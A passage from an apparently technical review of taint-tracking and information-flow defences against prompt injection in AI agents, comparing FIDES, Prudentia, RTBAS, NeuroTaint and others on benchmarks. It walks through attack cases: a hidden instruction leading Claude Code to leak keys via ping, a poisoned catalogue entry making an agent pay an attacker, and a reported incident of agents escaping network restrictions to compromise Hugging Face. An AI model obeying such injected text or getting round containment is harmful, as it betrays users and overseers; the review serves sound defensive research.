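- **Topology.** They compared a mesh, in which every agent has a link to every other, with a star, a ring, a hierarchy and five random networks.
- **Scale.** They used between 5 and 20 agents.
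- **Number of marked calls.** With five agents and 20 calls, they marked between 4 and 20.
- **Tool allocation.** They either scattered the marked calls at random or concentrated them in particular agents.

With five agents and four marked calls, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring, while the mesh matched the ideal network. Across nine topologies, utility loss tended to be lower in networks with a higher density, the share of possible links that a network contains (rank correlation −0.96). When ten calls were marked, loss tended to rise with the average path length between agents (correlation 0.87). Direct links explain both results because they keep sensitive context away from agents that don't need it.

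Adding agents reduced the loss, as did concentrating the marked calls in a few agents. But each extra link is another channel to monitor, and a mesh of 5 agents has 10 links, while a mesh of 20 has 190. Gregory and colleagues suggest sparser random networks as a compromise, with an example that would have 70% fewer links than a mesh on average. However, the five-agent network they drew at that setting had a density of 0.7, so it had only 30% fewer links.

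A simulation like this can show how labels spread over millions of runs if agents follow its rules, but not how many real tasks would fail. The loss measure counts calls made under a restrictive label, whether or not any policy would block them, so it overstates the loss for tools that may run in any context. It could also understate the loss, because a single blocked call can make a whole task fail. The correlations come from only nine networks, five of them single random draws, and density and path length are too closely related to separate their effects. Gregory and colleagues leave real workloads to future work.

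Their conclusion that design alone can't solve the problem needs less evidence, because marked calls themselves count towards the loss. If four out of 20 calls are marked, the loss is at least 20% in any network.

### How many tasks does enforcement stop?

Costa and colleagues measured the effect on task completion by running GPT-4o on AgentDojo's four simulated applications without attacks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The last column gives the percentage of tasks in which the right sequence of tool calls depends on data the agent finds along the way.

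| Application | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, checks on | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks on | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

Policy checks cut the basic planner's average completion rate across the four applications from 84% to 42%. FIDES fell only from 61% to 50%, so it was about 8 points ahead with checks on. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, its lead grew to 16 points. Travel is the exception because many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaves. The checks therefore didn't lower the basic planner's completion rate there, while FIDES still had the added difficulty of working with variables.

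These figures combine two losses. The drop from 84% to 61% comes from GPT-4o having to work with hidden data, before any policy blocks a call. For example, the planner sometimes confused variable names, or tainted its own context by fetching a list of channels it didn't need. A better model reduces this loss, and in travel o1 raised FIDES from 41% to 68%.

The further drop to 50% includes tasks that the policy blocked as intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a taint-tracking system can't distinguish from a prompt injection. A better model won't recover these tasks, because allowing them means trusting the file. Costa and colleagues also labelled each field separately, so their labels were fairly precise. A developer who marked whole emails or transactions as untrusted would presumably lose more tasks.

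### How often must a person be asked?

An agent can still complete a task after a call is blocked if somebody can approve the call. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to information-flow control because they compared protected agents with no approvals allowed to unprotected agents with no limits on their actions. In practice, they write, agents such as GitHub Copilot ask for approval before most consequential actions.

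They therefore count approvals. Each tool call that breaks the policy needs a person's approval, and the human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is the total number of these calls across all the tasks that the agent completes. A second measure, TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals. TCR@0 is the share it completes with no approvals, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate.

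The table shows results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. Prudentia is the agent Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES. Its load is calculated from the reduction they report.

| Agent | HITL load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with information-flow control | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

The gap between FIDES and Prudentia was wider with the newer o4-mini. FIDES completed 75.7% of tasks with a load of 36.8, and Prudentia completed 73.2% with a load of 19.2. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, that is roughly one approval for every two completed tasks with FIDES and one for every four with Prudentia.

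Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. This is close to a best case, because WASP's only legitimate tasks are posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires reading what strangers wrote.

Whether these figures show fewer prompts depends on the agent used for comparison. Information-flow control prompts the user less often than an agent that asks before every consequential call, but more often than one that rarely asks. Some products already take an approach between these two. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other organisations, Claude Code combines a model's assessment of each action with permission rules.

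The load is also a count of prompts in benchmark runs without attacks, where Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would approve every call. No people took part, so the figures don't measure how carefully anyone would read a prompt.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Hiding data in variables, as FIDES does, keeps the guarantee deterministic because ordinary code compares labels and decides what the planning model may see. But it requires more configuration. To benefit, a developer needs labels for individual fields and separate ceilings for a tool's arguments, and may also have to decide which restricted answers can influence a protected call.

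APPA isolates untrusted reading only when a task needs it. The agent starts a child branch, which inherits the conversation and its label, and the child reads the untrusted page. APPA then discards the child's transcript and returns only a value that fits a form the parent fixed in advance, such as a ticket number and a severity chosen from a list, with no free text allowed. A deterministic check confirms that the value fits the form, but the child can still choose a false value from the list, so whoever deploys the system must judge whether the answer counts as trusted.

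Kravchenko and colleagues tested how much such mechanisms help on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 corporate workflows. Using GPT-5.6 Luna, their agent completed 88% of tasks. It completed 56.5% without child branches and 35% without APPA's suggestions for clearing a block. No attacks succeeded in any of these settings. They designed the workflows to test recovery from blocks, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

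Prudentia's main addition is a simpler change that gives the planning model the labels on its data and the policies for its tools, so that the model can avoid calls that would fail. The enforcement code doesn't change, and the guarantee stays deterministic. A developer has to keep the policy descriptions matched to the real policies, but a mismatch only leaves tasks unfinished or causes extra prompts.

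### Dropping the labels of inputs that had no influence

In the example of the supplier's visit, the email didn't influence the room booking. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose giving a model's output only the labels of the inputs that influenced it. They tested two ways of finding those inputs, one based on documents retrieved into the prompt and the other on a language model that looks up similar stored examples. In more than 85% of cases in an agent setting, their method improved on a baseline that asked the model to predict the label itself.

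How much of the guarantee remains depends on how the method treats inputs it judges to have had no influence. According to Costa and colleagues, the method regenerates the response using only the influential inputs. An excluded email then can't directly affect the new response, although it may have affected which inputs the method kept.

If a system leaves the email in the prompt but drops its label, the guarantee becomes statistical. *Sightline* (2026), which deals with data flow in programs that call language models, explains that combining all the input labels never misses a flow, while any method that leaves some out may miss one, so its miss rate has to be reported. *GIF* (2026) measures influence by how much small changes to a stretch of input shift the model's output. Whoever configures the system then has to set a threshold for how much influence is too much. An attacker may need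 only a small influence, for instance to change one digit of an account number.

### Asking only when a check fails

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of selection with user confirmation. Before each step, a screener estimates which parts of the conversation matter for the next action. The screener is either a second language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly the output depends on each part of the input. RTBAS joins the labels of the relevant parts, masks everything with a more restrictive label than the joined one, and lets the model choose a tool call. If the call breaks the policy, RTBAS asks the user to confirm it.

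Zhong and colleagues argue that a mistaken screener can't compromise security, because of the masking. If the screener wrongly judges an attacker's email irrelevant, the model never sees the email. If it wrongly judges the email relevant, the context is marked untrusted and the user gets a needless prompt. The argument holds for the email's text, but the screener reads the email, so an attacker may influence which label it chooses. With four possible labels, that choice carries at most two bits of information per step. The policy check is still deterministic, but the number of prompts depends on how accurate the screener model is.

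The developer still has to label every source. RTBAS treats unlabelled text as trusted and public, so it never masks text that the developer forgot to label.

RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy across 629 attack cases from AgentDojo. One attack did not violate the policy because its injection was in text labelled as high-integrity, a real example of wrongly trusted data. Without attacks, task completion dropped by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the neural-network screener. Both roughly doubled running time and token use. Zhong and colleagues trained the neural network on 40 AgentDojo cases, so its results on the same benchmark may overstate its performance.

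The AgentDojo runs skipped forbidden calls instead of asking the user about them. A separate test covered prompts, using 37 tasks involving private data. Asking every time produced needless prompts in 11 tasks, compared with 3 for the language-model screener and 6 for the neural-network screener. Each screener also failed to ask in 4 tasks where private data was needed, and masked the data instead. Zhong and colleagues decided by hand which calls warranted a prompt, and no real users took part.

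### Endorsement and declassification

The remaining remedies deliberately lift a restriction. The code still enforces the labels deterministically after an endorsement or declassification, but the guarantee now depends on whether that exception was right.

Kolluri and colleagues point out that endorsing an email with ten tasks in it replaces ten approvals with one question. However, it also makes a malicious instruction easier to miss. Suppose an attacker wrote the email and added an eleventh task in tiny print, telling the agent to share a folder. A user who approves calls one by one would see an out-of-place prompt about sharing a folder. If the user endorses the email instead, the agent carries out all eleven tasks without asking, so the user has to notice the tiny print first. Endorsement therefore suits short texts that a person can read in full.

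Declassification needs a rule for each kind of release. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents with limited permissions, draws on an older scheme that sorts these rules by what information may be released, who may release it, where and when. A developer can make any of these settings too broad. Developers can automate part of the work, for example with code that removes account numbers before releasing a document, but that code has to be correct.

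If a language model grants the exceptions, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. SafeFlow and Agent libOS both limit the model's role. In SafeFlow, as Dai and colleagues describe it, a model may point to evidence, but its explanation can't authorise a release by itself. Agent libOS lets classifiers refuse or escalate a call but never approve one. Signatures can help a person or a fixed rule decide whether to grant an exception, since a signed document has a known author. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a signature proves where the document came from, not that it is safe.

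### Do strict labels lead people to choose unsafe settings?

Much of the work on these remedies relies on the argument that if a system blocks too much, users start approving prompts by habit, and developers add exemptions or relabel sources as trusted. An overcautious configuration could then be less safe than a moderate one. The evidence is much better for the early steps of this argument than for the later ones.

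| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| More restrictive labels affect more calls | Follows from how labels combine. Gregory and colleagues measured it in simulation. |
| Policy checks stop legitimate tasks | Costa and colleagues measured it on AgentDojo. |
| Calls that break the policy lead to prompts | Kolluri and colleagues counted them in benchmark runs, with approval assumed. |
| Frequent prompts lead people to approve without reading | Kolluri and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues assert it for agents. The former cite earlier research on other kinds of alerts. Kravchenko and colleagues leave approval fatigue to future work. |
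| Developers respond by loosening the configuration | *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists overly permissive policies as a typical human error, but doesn't measure how often people make it or whether strict labels cause it. |

The claim about habit is plausible, but Zhong and colleagues mention that frustrated users may instead abandon the system altogether. A user who goes back to paying invoices by hand is in no danger from prompt injection, so the argument needs evidence about how many users respond in each way.

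Strict filtering has been loosened in at least one documented case, when GitHub set a lower integrity minimum for the Repo Assist workflow. GitHub also restricted what that workflow can do, so the case shows that strict filtering creates pressure to loosen it, but not that the result is careless.

The way labels combine is another reason to expect trouble. In the earlier example of 20 calls, correcting one of three wrong labels reduced the share of affected calls by only five points, whereas marking every source as trusted would reduce it to zero. A developer who judges changes by how often the agent gets stuck will therefore find recklessly trusting every source much more effective than carefully correcting one label.

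The ways of loosening also differ in how much protection they remove. Suppose a user carefully reads 90% of prompts when they are rare but only 50% when they are common. If careful reading always catches an attack, an attacker's call that triggers a prompt succeeds 10% of the time when prompts are rare and 50% when they are common. If the developer relabels the attacker's source as trusted, there may be no prompt at all, and every such call can run. An exemption falls in between, because it removes the integrity check from one tool in every run but leaves the others protected. A developer whose agent keeps getting stuck should first find out whether outsiders can write to the source. If they can, hiding its text or endorsing single items gives up much less protection than trusting the whole source.

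## What can deterministic enforcement miss when every label is right?

A failure of a taint-tracking defence is a configuration error if a different label, policy or exemption would have stopped the attack and still let the agent do its task. If every setting either lets the attack through or prevents the task, the failure is a limit of the method, and configuring the defence more carefully won't fix it.

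*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, that exploited what this test counts as a configuration error. An instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out through ping, a command that checks whether another computer responds. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data, but ping was mistakenly exempt. Removing the exemption would have stopped the attack, though users would occasionally have had to approve a ping command.

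### Influence that a tracker may not record

A tracker has to connect what an agent reads with what it does later. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al., 2026) identifies three ways that connection can be lost. An agent may paraphrase a web page, leaving none of the original wording in its report. A poisoned search result may change which tool the agent calls without appearing in the call. Or the agent may save a document in one session and use it days later in another.

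Whether a defence misses indirect influence depends on how it tracks data. ZeptoClaw searches for copied text, so it misses paraphrases. FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues, applies the untrusted label to a paraphrase of an untrusted page and to any decision the model makes after reading that page. Within a session, it therefore tends to label too much rather than miss influence. FIDES also labels whatever a tool writes to storage, which covers later sessions if the implementation saves those labels.

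Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to identify which untrusted source actually influenced which call. It audits the log of a run afterwards, so it can't block anything. NeuroTaint builds a graph that links tool results to later calls, and it stores source labels with anything the agent saves, so the links survive into later sessions. For each call to a sink, it looks for evidence in this order:

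1. It adds a unique marker to text from each source and checks whether the marker appears in the call's arguments.
2. It finds the longest sequence of characters that the source and an argument share in the same order, allowing gaps. A match covering at least 15% of the shorter text counts as evidence.
3. It compares the meaning of the two texts using embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, and accepts a similarity of 0.60 or more.
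4. It repeats that comparison on small chunks of the source, because one planted sentence barely affects the overall meaning of a long page.
5. If nothing matches, it replaces the source's text with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call.

NeuroTaint can trace influence more precisely than a context label can, but its verdicts are probabilistic because the answer at step 5 is a model's prediction, with a self-reported confidence score.

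To test it, Cai and colleagues wrote TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content is supposed to influence a sink in half of the scenarios but not in the other half, although those may also contain both a source and a sink. Cai and colleagues ran each scenario five times with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and used each detector's majority verdict. The table compares NeuroTaint with a baseline they call FIDES.

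| Type of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Untrusted content influences the sink** | | | |
| Exact or nearly exact copying | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Evidence spread over several fragments | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Paraphrase over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Effect on a decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Reuse across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
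| Trusted source or unlabelled surface | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Borderline changes of meaning | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **No influence** | | | |
| Source and sink both appear | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Source and sink share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| The model could have known the content anyway | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Clean run | 40 | 0 | 0 |

NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the influences, compared with 54% for the baseline, and 92.1% of its flags were correct, compared with 50.5%. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for the baseline. However, NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the call merely dealt with the same topic as the source.

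### Is the baseline a fair version of FIDES?

The baseline gets the same lists of sources and sinks as NeuroTaint, but it isn't a faithful version of FIDES. The baseline mainly checks for a known path of tool calls from a source to a sink. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have an F1 of 0.667, higher than the baseline's.

Some of the baseline's misses seem to come from a problem with the test setup. The baseline flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses, and Cai and colleagues don't explain why. Without those frameworks, the share of influences it found rises from 54% to 67.5%.

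The misses on decisions depart most clearly from the published design. In one scenario, a poisoned search result tells the agent to send its findings to an outside address. A planner built as Costa and colleagues describe would either hide the result from the model or mark the context untrusted. If it marked the context untrusted, a policy requiring a trusted context would block the call, whatever the model's reason for making it.

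Cai and colleagues attribute the misses across sessions to labels that disappear when a session ends. This can happen to a real agent, but a developer can prevent it by saving the labels. Judging by the category's name, the misses on "trusted-source" and "unlabeled-surface" scenarios also look like gaps in labelling. By the test at the start of this section, these would be configuration errors.

The false alarms are a better criticism of FIDES. The baseline raised an alarm in 94 of the 140 scenarios where a source and a sink both appeared without any influence between them. A context label has the same weakness because it can't show whether the model used what it read. TaintBench is therefore good evidence that checking tool paths is a poor way to trace influence, but only weak evidence that FIDES lets such influence through. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark of injection attacks, both detectors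 had an F1 above 0.99.

### Harm inside a permitted flow

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare the reviews of three hotels near a conference and message a colleague, Dana, with a recommendation. The owner of one hotel has posted a review claiming that the other two will be closed for building work that week. The review gives the agent no instructions and looks like any other. With FIDES, the run goes like this:

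1. The agent fetches the reviews. They are untrusted and public, so the planner stores them in a variable.
2. A quarantined model writes a recommendation based on them, which is also untrusted and public.
3. The planning model, whose context is still trusted, calls send_message with Dana as the recipient and the variable as the message.
4. The policy requires a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message, so the call runs.

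Dana books the owner's hotel because of a false claim, even though every label was right and Costa and colleagues suggest this policy for messages that draw on a web search. Requiring a trusted message would block the task, as with the earlier email summary. Outsiders write the reviews, so a correct label would always mark them as untrusted, and the failure is a limit of the method for this task.

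Costa and colleagues call attacks of this sort text-to-text attacks. The attacker changes what the agent writes without changing its sequence of actions or exposing confidential data. They exclude these attacks from their count of successful injections, so an attacker might still be able to mislead a user despite their result of zero.

A constrained output type reduces the harm. If the quarantined model must return one of the three hotel names, the owner can't add a link, a telephone number or an instruction for Dana. A choice among three names carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. That is still enough for the owner to determine which hotel is chosen, because the type doesn't ensure that the answer is true.

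The limit also applies to each answer separately. FIDES combines types with a join, and

bool ⊔ bool = bool,

where bool is the type of a yes-or-no answer. An agent that asks 20 such questions about an attacker's email can receive 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million possibilities, but its context still has the type bool. A policy that accepts bool on the grounds that one bit is harmless would therefore accept all 20. The developer could correct this with a rule that counts the answers, since Costa and colleagues note that their planning loop can be extended to check the history of a run.

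A restricted answer may also protect only the decision to act, leaving the details of the action open to attack. In the earlier calendar example, a yes-or-no answer confirms that an email asks for a meeting. The quarantined model then extracts the date, time and participants from the same email, and the planner passes them to the calendar tool without reading them. An attacker who requests a meeting can therefore choose who is invited, unless the policy also covers the calendar tool's arguments.

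Confidential information can leak even when no confidential data leaves the system, because an observer may infer something from which permitted calls an agent makes. Chinaei (2026) argues in *Causality Laundering* that an observer may also infer something from the refusal of a call. The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove doesn't cover inferences from the sequence of calls, and they think one that did would be too restrictive to be practical.

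### Trusted sources that an attacker takes over

A label can be right when a developer assigns it and become wrong later. Suppose an attacker steals the password of a project maintainer whose comments an agent treats as trusted. The attacker's comments come from the maintainer's account, so they get the trusted label, and a protected tool can act on them. The settings contain no mistake until somebody notices the theft, but leaving the account on the trusted list after that is a configuration error.

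This risk grows with the number of people a source depends on. Suppose 200 employees can write to an internal handbook, and each account independently has a 0.5% chance of being taken over in a year. The chance of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The developer can limit the damage with checks that apply even to trusted data, such as requiring approval for every payment to a new account.

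Sometimes the attacker is inside the trusted source from the start. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets pages offer tools to agents. An online shop's page usually runs scripts from advertisers and analytics companies alongside the shop's own code. Browsers give all this code the same origin, so a compromised advertising script can register tools just as the shop can.

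In their defence, WebMCP-Phalanx, the browser gives the script that registers a tool a credential that other scripts can't forge. Only a script with that credential can replace or remove the tool. This reduced successful attempts to replace or remove the shop's tools from 20 out of 20 to none. The browser also labels each tool according to whether it has a verified owner and whether it behaves as declared. Lee and colleagues then tested whether the labels helped against malicious instructions in the tools' text. The table shows how many of 80 attacks succeeded in each condition.

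| Defence | Instructions in a tool's description | Instructions in a tool's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
| Labels only | 71 | 38 |
| Labels, and a fixed rule that strips the text | 25 | 2 |
| Labels, and a quarantined model that inspects the text | 0 | 2 |

Labels alone made almost no difference, and the small changes could be due to chance. The browser treats tools without a verified owner as untrusted, but any script that registers a tool gets a credential, so the attacker's tools pass this check. The browser also labels a tool's output when the tool is registered, before the output exists. In this experiment the agent saw the labels but nothing was blocked because of them. A strict rule blocking tools without a verified owner would still have let the same attacks through.

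The shared origin could be seen as a labelling mistake. If a source takes the combined label of everyone who can write to it, a page with an advertiser's script on it should be untrusted. That label would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from using the shop's own checkout tool wherever a policy requires trust. To tell the shop's tools from the advertiser's, the browser would have to identify which script registered each tool, and the site would have to declare which scripts it trusts. Lee and colleagues recommend adding both to the standard. An agent's developer can't supply this information, so only a change to the standard could remove the limit.

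The quarantined model did much better than labels but provides no guarantee. When Lee and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the model's instructions and could revise failed attempts, nearly all attacks through tool descriptions succeeded.

In another test, the browser removed a malicious tool when the user moved to another page. This lowered the attack success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the tool's output was still in the agent's conversation. When WebMCP-Phalanx also invalidated the labels on that output, the rate fell to zero. Similarly, removing the stolen maintainer account from the trusted list does not affect comments the agent has already read.

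### The case for deterministic boundaries

Despite these gaps, training a model can't replace enforcement, according to Bhattarai and Vu (2026) in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. The user's request and an attacker's document reach the model as a single stream, so an attacker can imitate any marker that identifies a trusted instruction. A model, or a filter that reads the same stream, therefore has to judge authority from content the attacker may have written. Bhattarai and Vu conclude that a reliable record of where text came from has to exist outside the model, and that ordinary code has to check it before an action runs.

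The theorem is weaker than this conclusion may suggest. It states that for any learned separator, some attacker text will succeed with a probability above zero, which could be tiny. The proof is only a sketch, and it largely assumes that an attacker can always find such text. The theorem is still a good reason not to call a learned defence a guarantee.

Bhattarai and Vu propose an architecture called Trinity, in which the model can only suggest actions from a fixed list and a deterministic gate allows or denies each one. One of their theorems states that if the gate works correctly, no model output can cause a denied action to run. This follows almost directly from the definition of the gate, and it does not establish whether the allowed actions are safe.

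One of their sample policies requires the user's confirmation before the agent reads confidential data, but only if the most recent input was untrusted. If the agent reads an attacker's web page and then an internal document, the most recent input is internal and the rule no longer applies, even though the attacker's instructions are still in the model's context. The agent could then read confidential data without asking, although another rule would stop it from emailing that data without declassification. A label covering the whole context would fix this configuration error.

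Bhattarai and Vu concede that preventing forbidden actions doesn't prevent all harm, since a user who is allowed to send email can still send something harmful. They also accept that the gate is hard to design and that Trinity can't perfectly clean free text. They propose targets for testing Trinity, including no executed policy violations and a loss of less than 10% in task success, but report no results. The task success target is ambitious, since FIDES trailed an unprotected planner by much more than that in the GPT-4o tests on AgentDojo.

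*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the more practical argument that people can read an explicit policy, analyse it, and tighten it without undoing earlier protection. If a developer narrows the set of permitted actions and nothing else changes, every action that was blocked before is still blocked, whereas retraining a model offers no comparable assurance.

The paper also examines eleven attacks on real agents and finds an insecure information flow in every one. This is evidence that suitable rules could address many attacks, but the researchers already knew how each attack worked, while a developer writing a policy has to anticipate them.

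The hardest objection the paper considers is that capable agents will find ways around any boundary. In one incident, OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions during internal training and evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents couldn't connect to the internet directly, but they could use a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests for them. The paper attributes the breach to an unguarded path and argues that it doesn't prove containment is impossible. That seems right, since someone could have restricted the service, but the breach also shows that an inventory of sinks has to include indirect routes.

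The paper acknowledges that an enforced policy may not match what people intended, and that untrusted data, such as the hotel review, can do harm through a tool's arguments even when the agent follows no instruction in it. It gives robust models a role alongside enforcement, provided that security doesn't depend on them alone.

But the model's judgement and the user's own checking may be the only protection left inside a permitted flow. When Cai and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini with Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent's model on TaintBench, the share of intended influences that NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. They take this as a sign that the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached a sink. The drop doesn't measure how many, because attacks that the model resisted and attacks that NeuroTaint overlooked both count as misses.

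## Should developers, tool servers or language models assign the labels?

To assign an integrity label correctly, one must know who can write to the source, and that knowledge is often spread across several parties. For example, the supplier of a help-desk system knows that each ticket has a field for text written by the customer. The company that uses the system knows that incoming emails also become tickets. A language model that labels the system's tools usually has only the tool descriptions to work from.

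### Who assigns labels now

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026, and classified how people take part in each one's security decisions. Eight of the papers describe a scheme for labelling data, tools or agents. These schemes include PFI, which divides agents into trusted and untrusted ones, and f-secure, which keeps untrusted input out of planning. They also include a 2025 protocol called SafeFlow, which is different from the system of the same name that Dai and colleagues tested. AgentArmor and a tagging scheme for MCP tools, both discussed below, are also among the eight.

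| Who assigns the labels | Designs | What the labeller has to know |
|---|---|---|
| End user | CaMeL, PFI | Which tools and agents deserve trust |
| Developer or administrator, at deployment | AgentArmor, f-secure, the tagging scheme for MCP tools | What each tool reads and changes, and who can write to it |
| Security expert | FIDES, the 2025 SafeFlow | All of that, and how information-flow labels combine |
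| Software, with a person checking | The method of Siddiqui and colleagues | Enough to notice a wrong label |

Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the material, then one coded the rest and the other spot-checked it. Some entries are debatable. For example, Siddiqui and colleagues' method selects which labels to carry forward, so somebody still has to label the inputs. FIDES may be designed for experts, but Microsoft now offers it to any developer who uses Agent Framework. The coding also doesn't separate developers who build agents from those who supply tools, although the two groups know different things and may have different interests.

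None of the 21 production systems or the plugins offered trust labelling to users. Microsoft released its version of FIDES after the survey, and GitHub's integrity levels, which were in preview at the time, already let maintainers list trusted users. Other controls are still much more common. Fifteen of the systems prompt for approval at runtime, and 16 let people limit which files, tools or networks the agent can reach.

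Wang, Li and Tian doubt that labelling effort explains this gap, because companies also haven't adopted the designs that need less labelling. They suggest that people can readily judge whether an action is risky but don't think of data sources as trusted or untrusted. They ran no user study, and the gap could have other causes, such as enforcement blocking some tasks. If they are right, that is a reason not to ask end users for labels, but it has little bearing on whether developers should assign them.

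### What an MCP server can declare

A tool's supplier knows how the tool works and could label it once for every customer. MCP gives suppliers a limited way to do this. Since March 2025, a server has been able to annotate each of its tools with a display title and four true-or-false values.

| Annotation | What a value of true means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false |
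| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true |
| idempotentHint | A client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool interacts with outside entities, not just a closed domain | true |

By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can make destructive changes and reach the outside world. However, the Model Context Protocol project acknowledged in a March 2026 blog post that many servers have no annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

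Of the four, openWorldHint is the closest to an integrity label, because a client can treat the tool's output as suspect when the value is true. But all four are only hints, and a server can declare a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. The specification requires clients to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The specification lets each client decide how much weight to give annotations. According to the project, most clients trust every server the user has installed. A user who installs a currency converter therefore also accepts the supplier's description of its risks.

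Trusting a server to describe its tools honestly is different from trusting the data those tools return. For example, a company can trust its own mail server's annotations even though the server may return emails written by strangers.

### Labels inferred from annotations

A framework could save developers work by inferring labels from the annotations. Suppose it labels a tool's output as trusted if openWorldHint is false and untrusted otherwise. The table shows the labels this rule would give the outputs of five honestly annotated tools.

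| Tool | openWorldHint | Inferred label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | true | untrusted | untrusted |
| Calculator without annotations | true, by default | untrusted | trusted |
| Email sender that returns only a status code | true | untrusted | trusted |
| Search of a company's customer database | false | trusted | untrusted |
| Reader for the user's downloads folder | false | trusted | untrusted |

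The last two errors are dangerous even though the annotations were honest. The annotation describes what the tool can reach, but integrity depends on who wrote the text it finds. The project also points out that "external" could mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs. A supplier therefore can't choose a single value that suits every customer.

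Skipping the sink policy checks for every tool whose readOnlyHint is true would also fail. The fetch_page tool described earlier modifies nothing, so the annotation would be accurate, but an attacker can still use the tool to send data out.

False annotations make matters worse. Suppose a company connects its purchasing agent to another firm's catalogue search, which returns product descriptions that any vendor can write. The firm has set openWorldHint to false, either maliciously or because it wants its customers to see fewer warnings. The run could then go like this:

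1. A user asks the agent to find the cheapest printer paper and pay for it. The context is trusted and public.
2. The agent searches the catalogue. One of the descriptions contains an instruction to settle an overdue invoice first, followed by an account number.
3. The framework sees that openWorldHint is false and labels the results trusted and public. It hides only untrusted text, so the main model reads the instruction.
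4. The model calls send_money with the attacker's account number. The context is still trusted, and the call runs.

A client can prevent this by letting a server's declaration tighten a label but never loosen it. Let ℓ_client be the label from the developer or the framework's default, and ℓ_server the label inferred from the annotation. The framework then uses

ℓ = ℓ_client ⊔ ℓ_server.

If the client's default is untrusted, the false annotation in step 3 has no effect. A dishonest server can still get its output marked as untrusted, but this only blocks some of the agent's work, which the user will notice. However, the developer has to label every source the agent should trust, so the annotations save no work on the labels where a mistake is most dangerous.

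This rule fits the Model Context Protocol project's distinction between hints and contracts. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, the project treats it as a contract, which belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. A declaration that raises data to trusted is therefore a contract, but a hint works well for declaring data untrusted, because a client loses no protection by believing it.

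### Proposals for trust labels in MCP

A more direct approach is for servers to declare trust explicitly. Developers at GitHub and OpenAI have proposed this in Specification Enhancement Proposal SEP-1913, *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations*, after running into gaps while using the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in production. The proposal was still listed as a draft on 20 April 2026 in the charter for the MCP interest group that discusses annotations. Other developers have proposed narrower annotations called trustedHint, secretHint and unsafeOutputHint.

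The interest group can make recommendations but can't change the specification. One of its open questions is whether servers should be able to annotate individual responses as well as tools. This matters for integrity because the same tool can return a colleague's note on one call and a stranger's comment on the next. With per-response labels, the server could mark only the stranger's comment as untrusted, instead of having to mark everything the tool returns.

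Servers can supply labels without a new standard, because Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools have a metadata field, _meta, that accepts custom keys. The MCP project considers _meta a reasonable place for information that matters only when one organisation runs both the server and the client, since other clients ignore keys they don't recognise.

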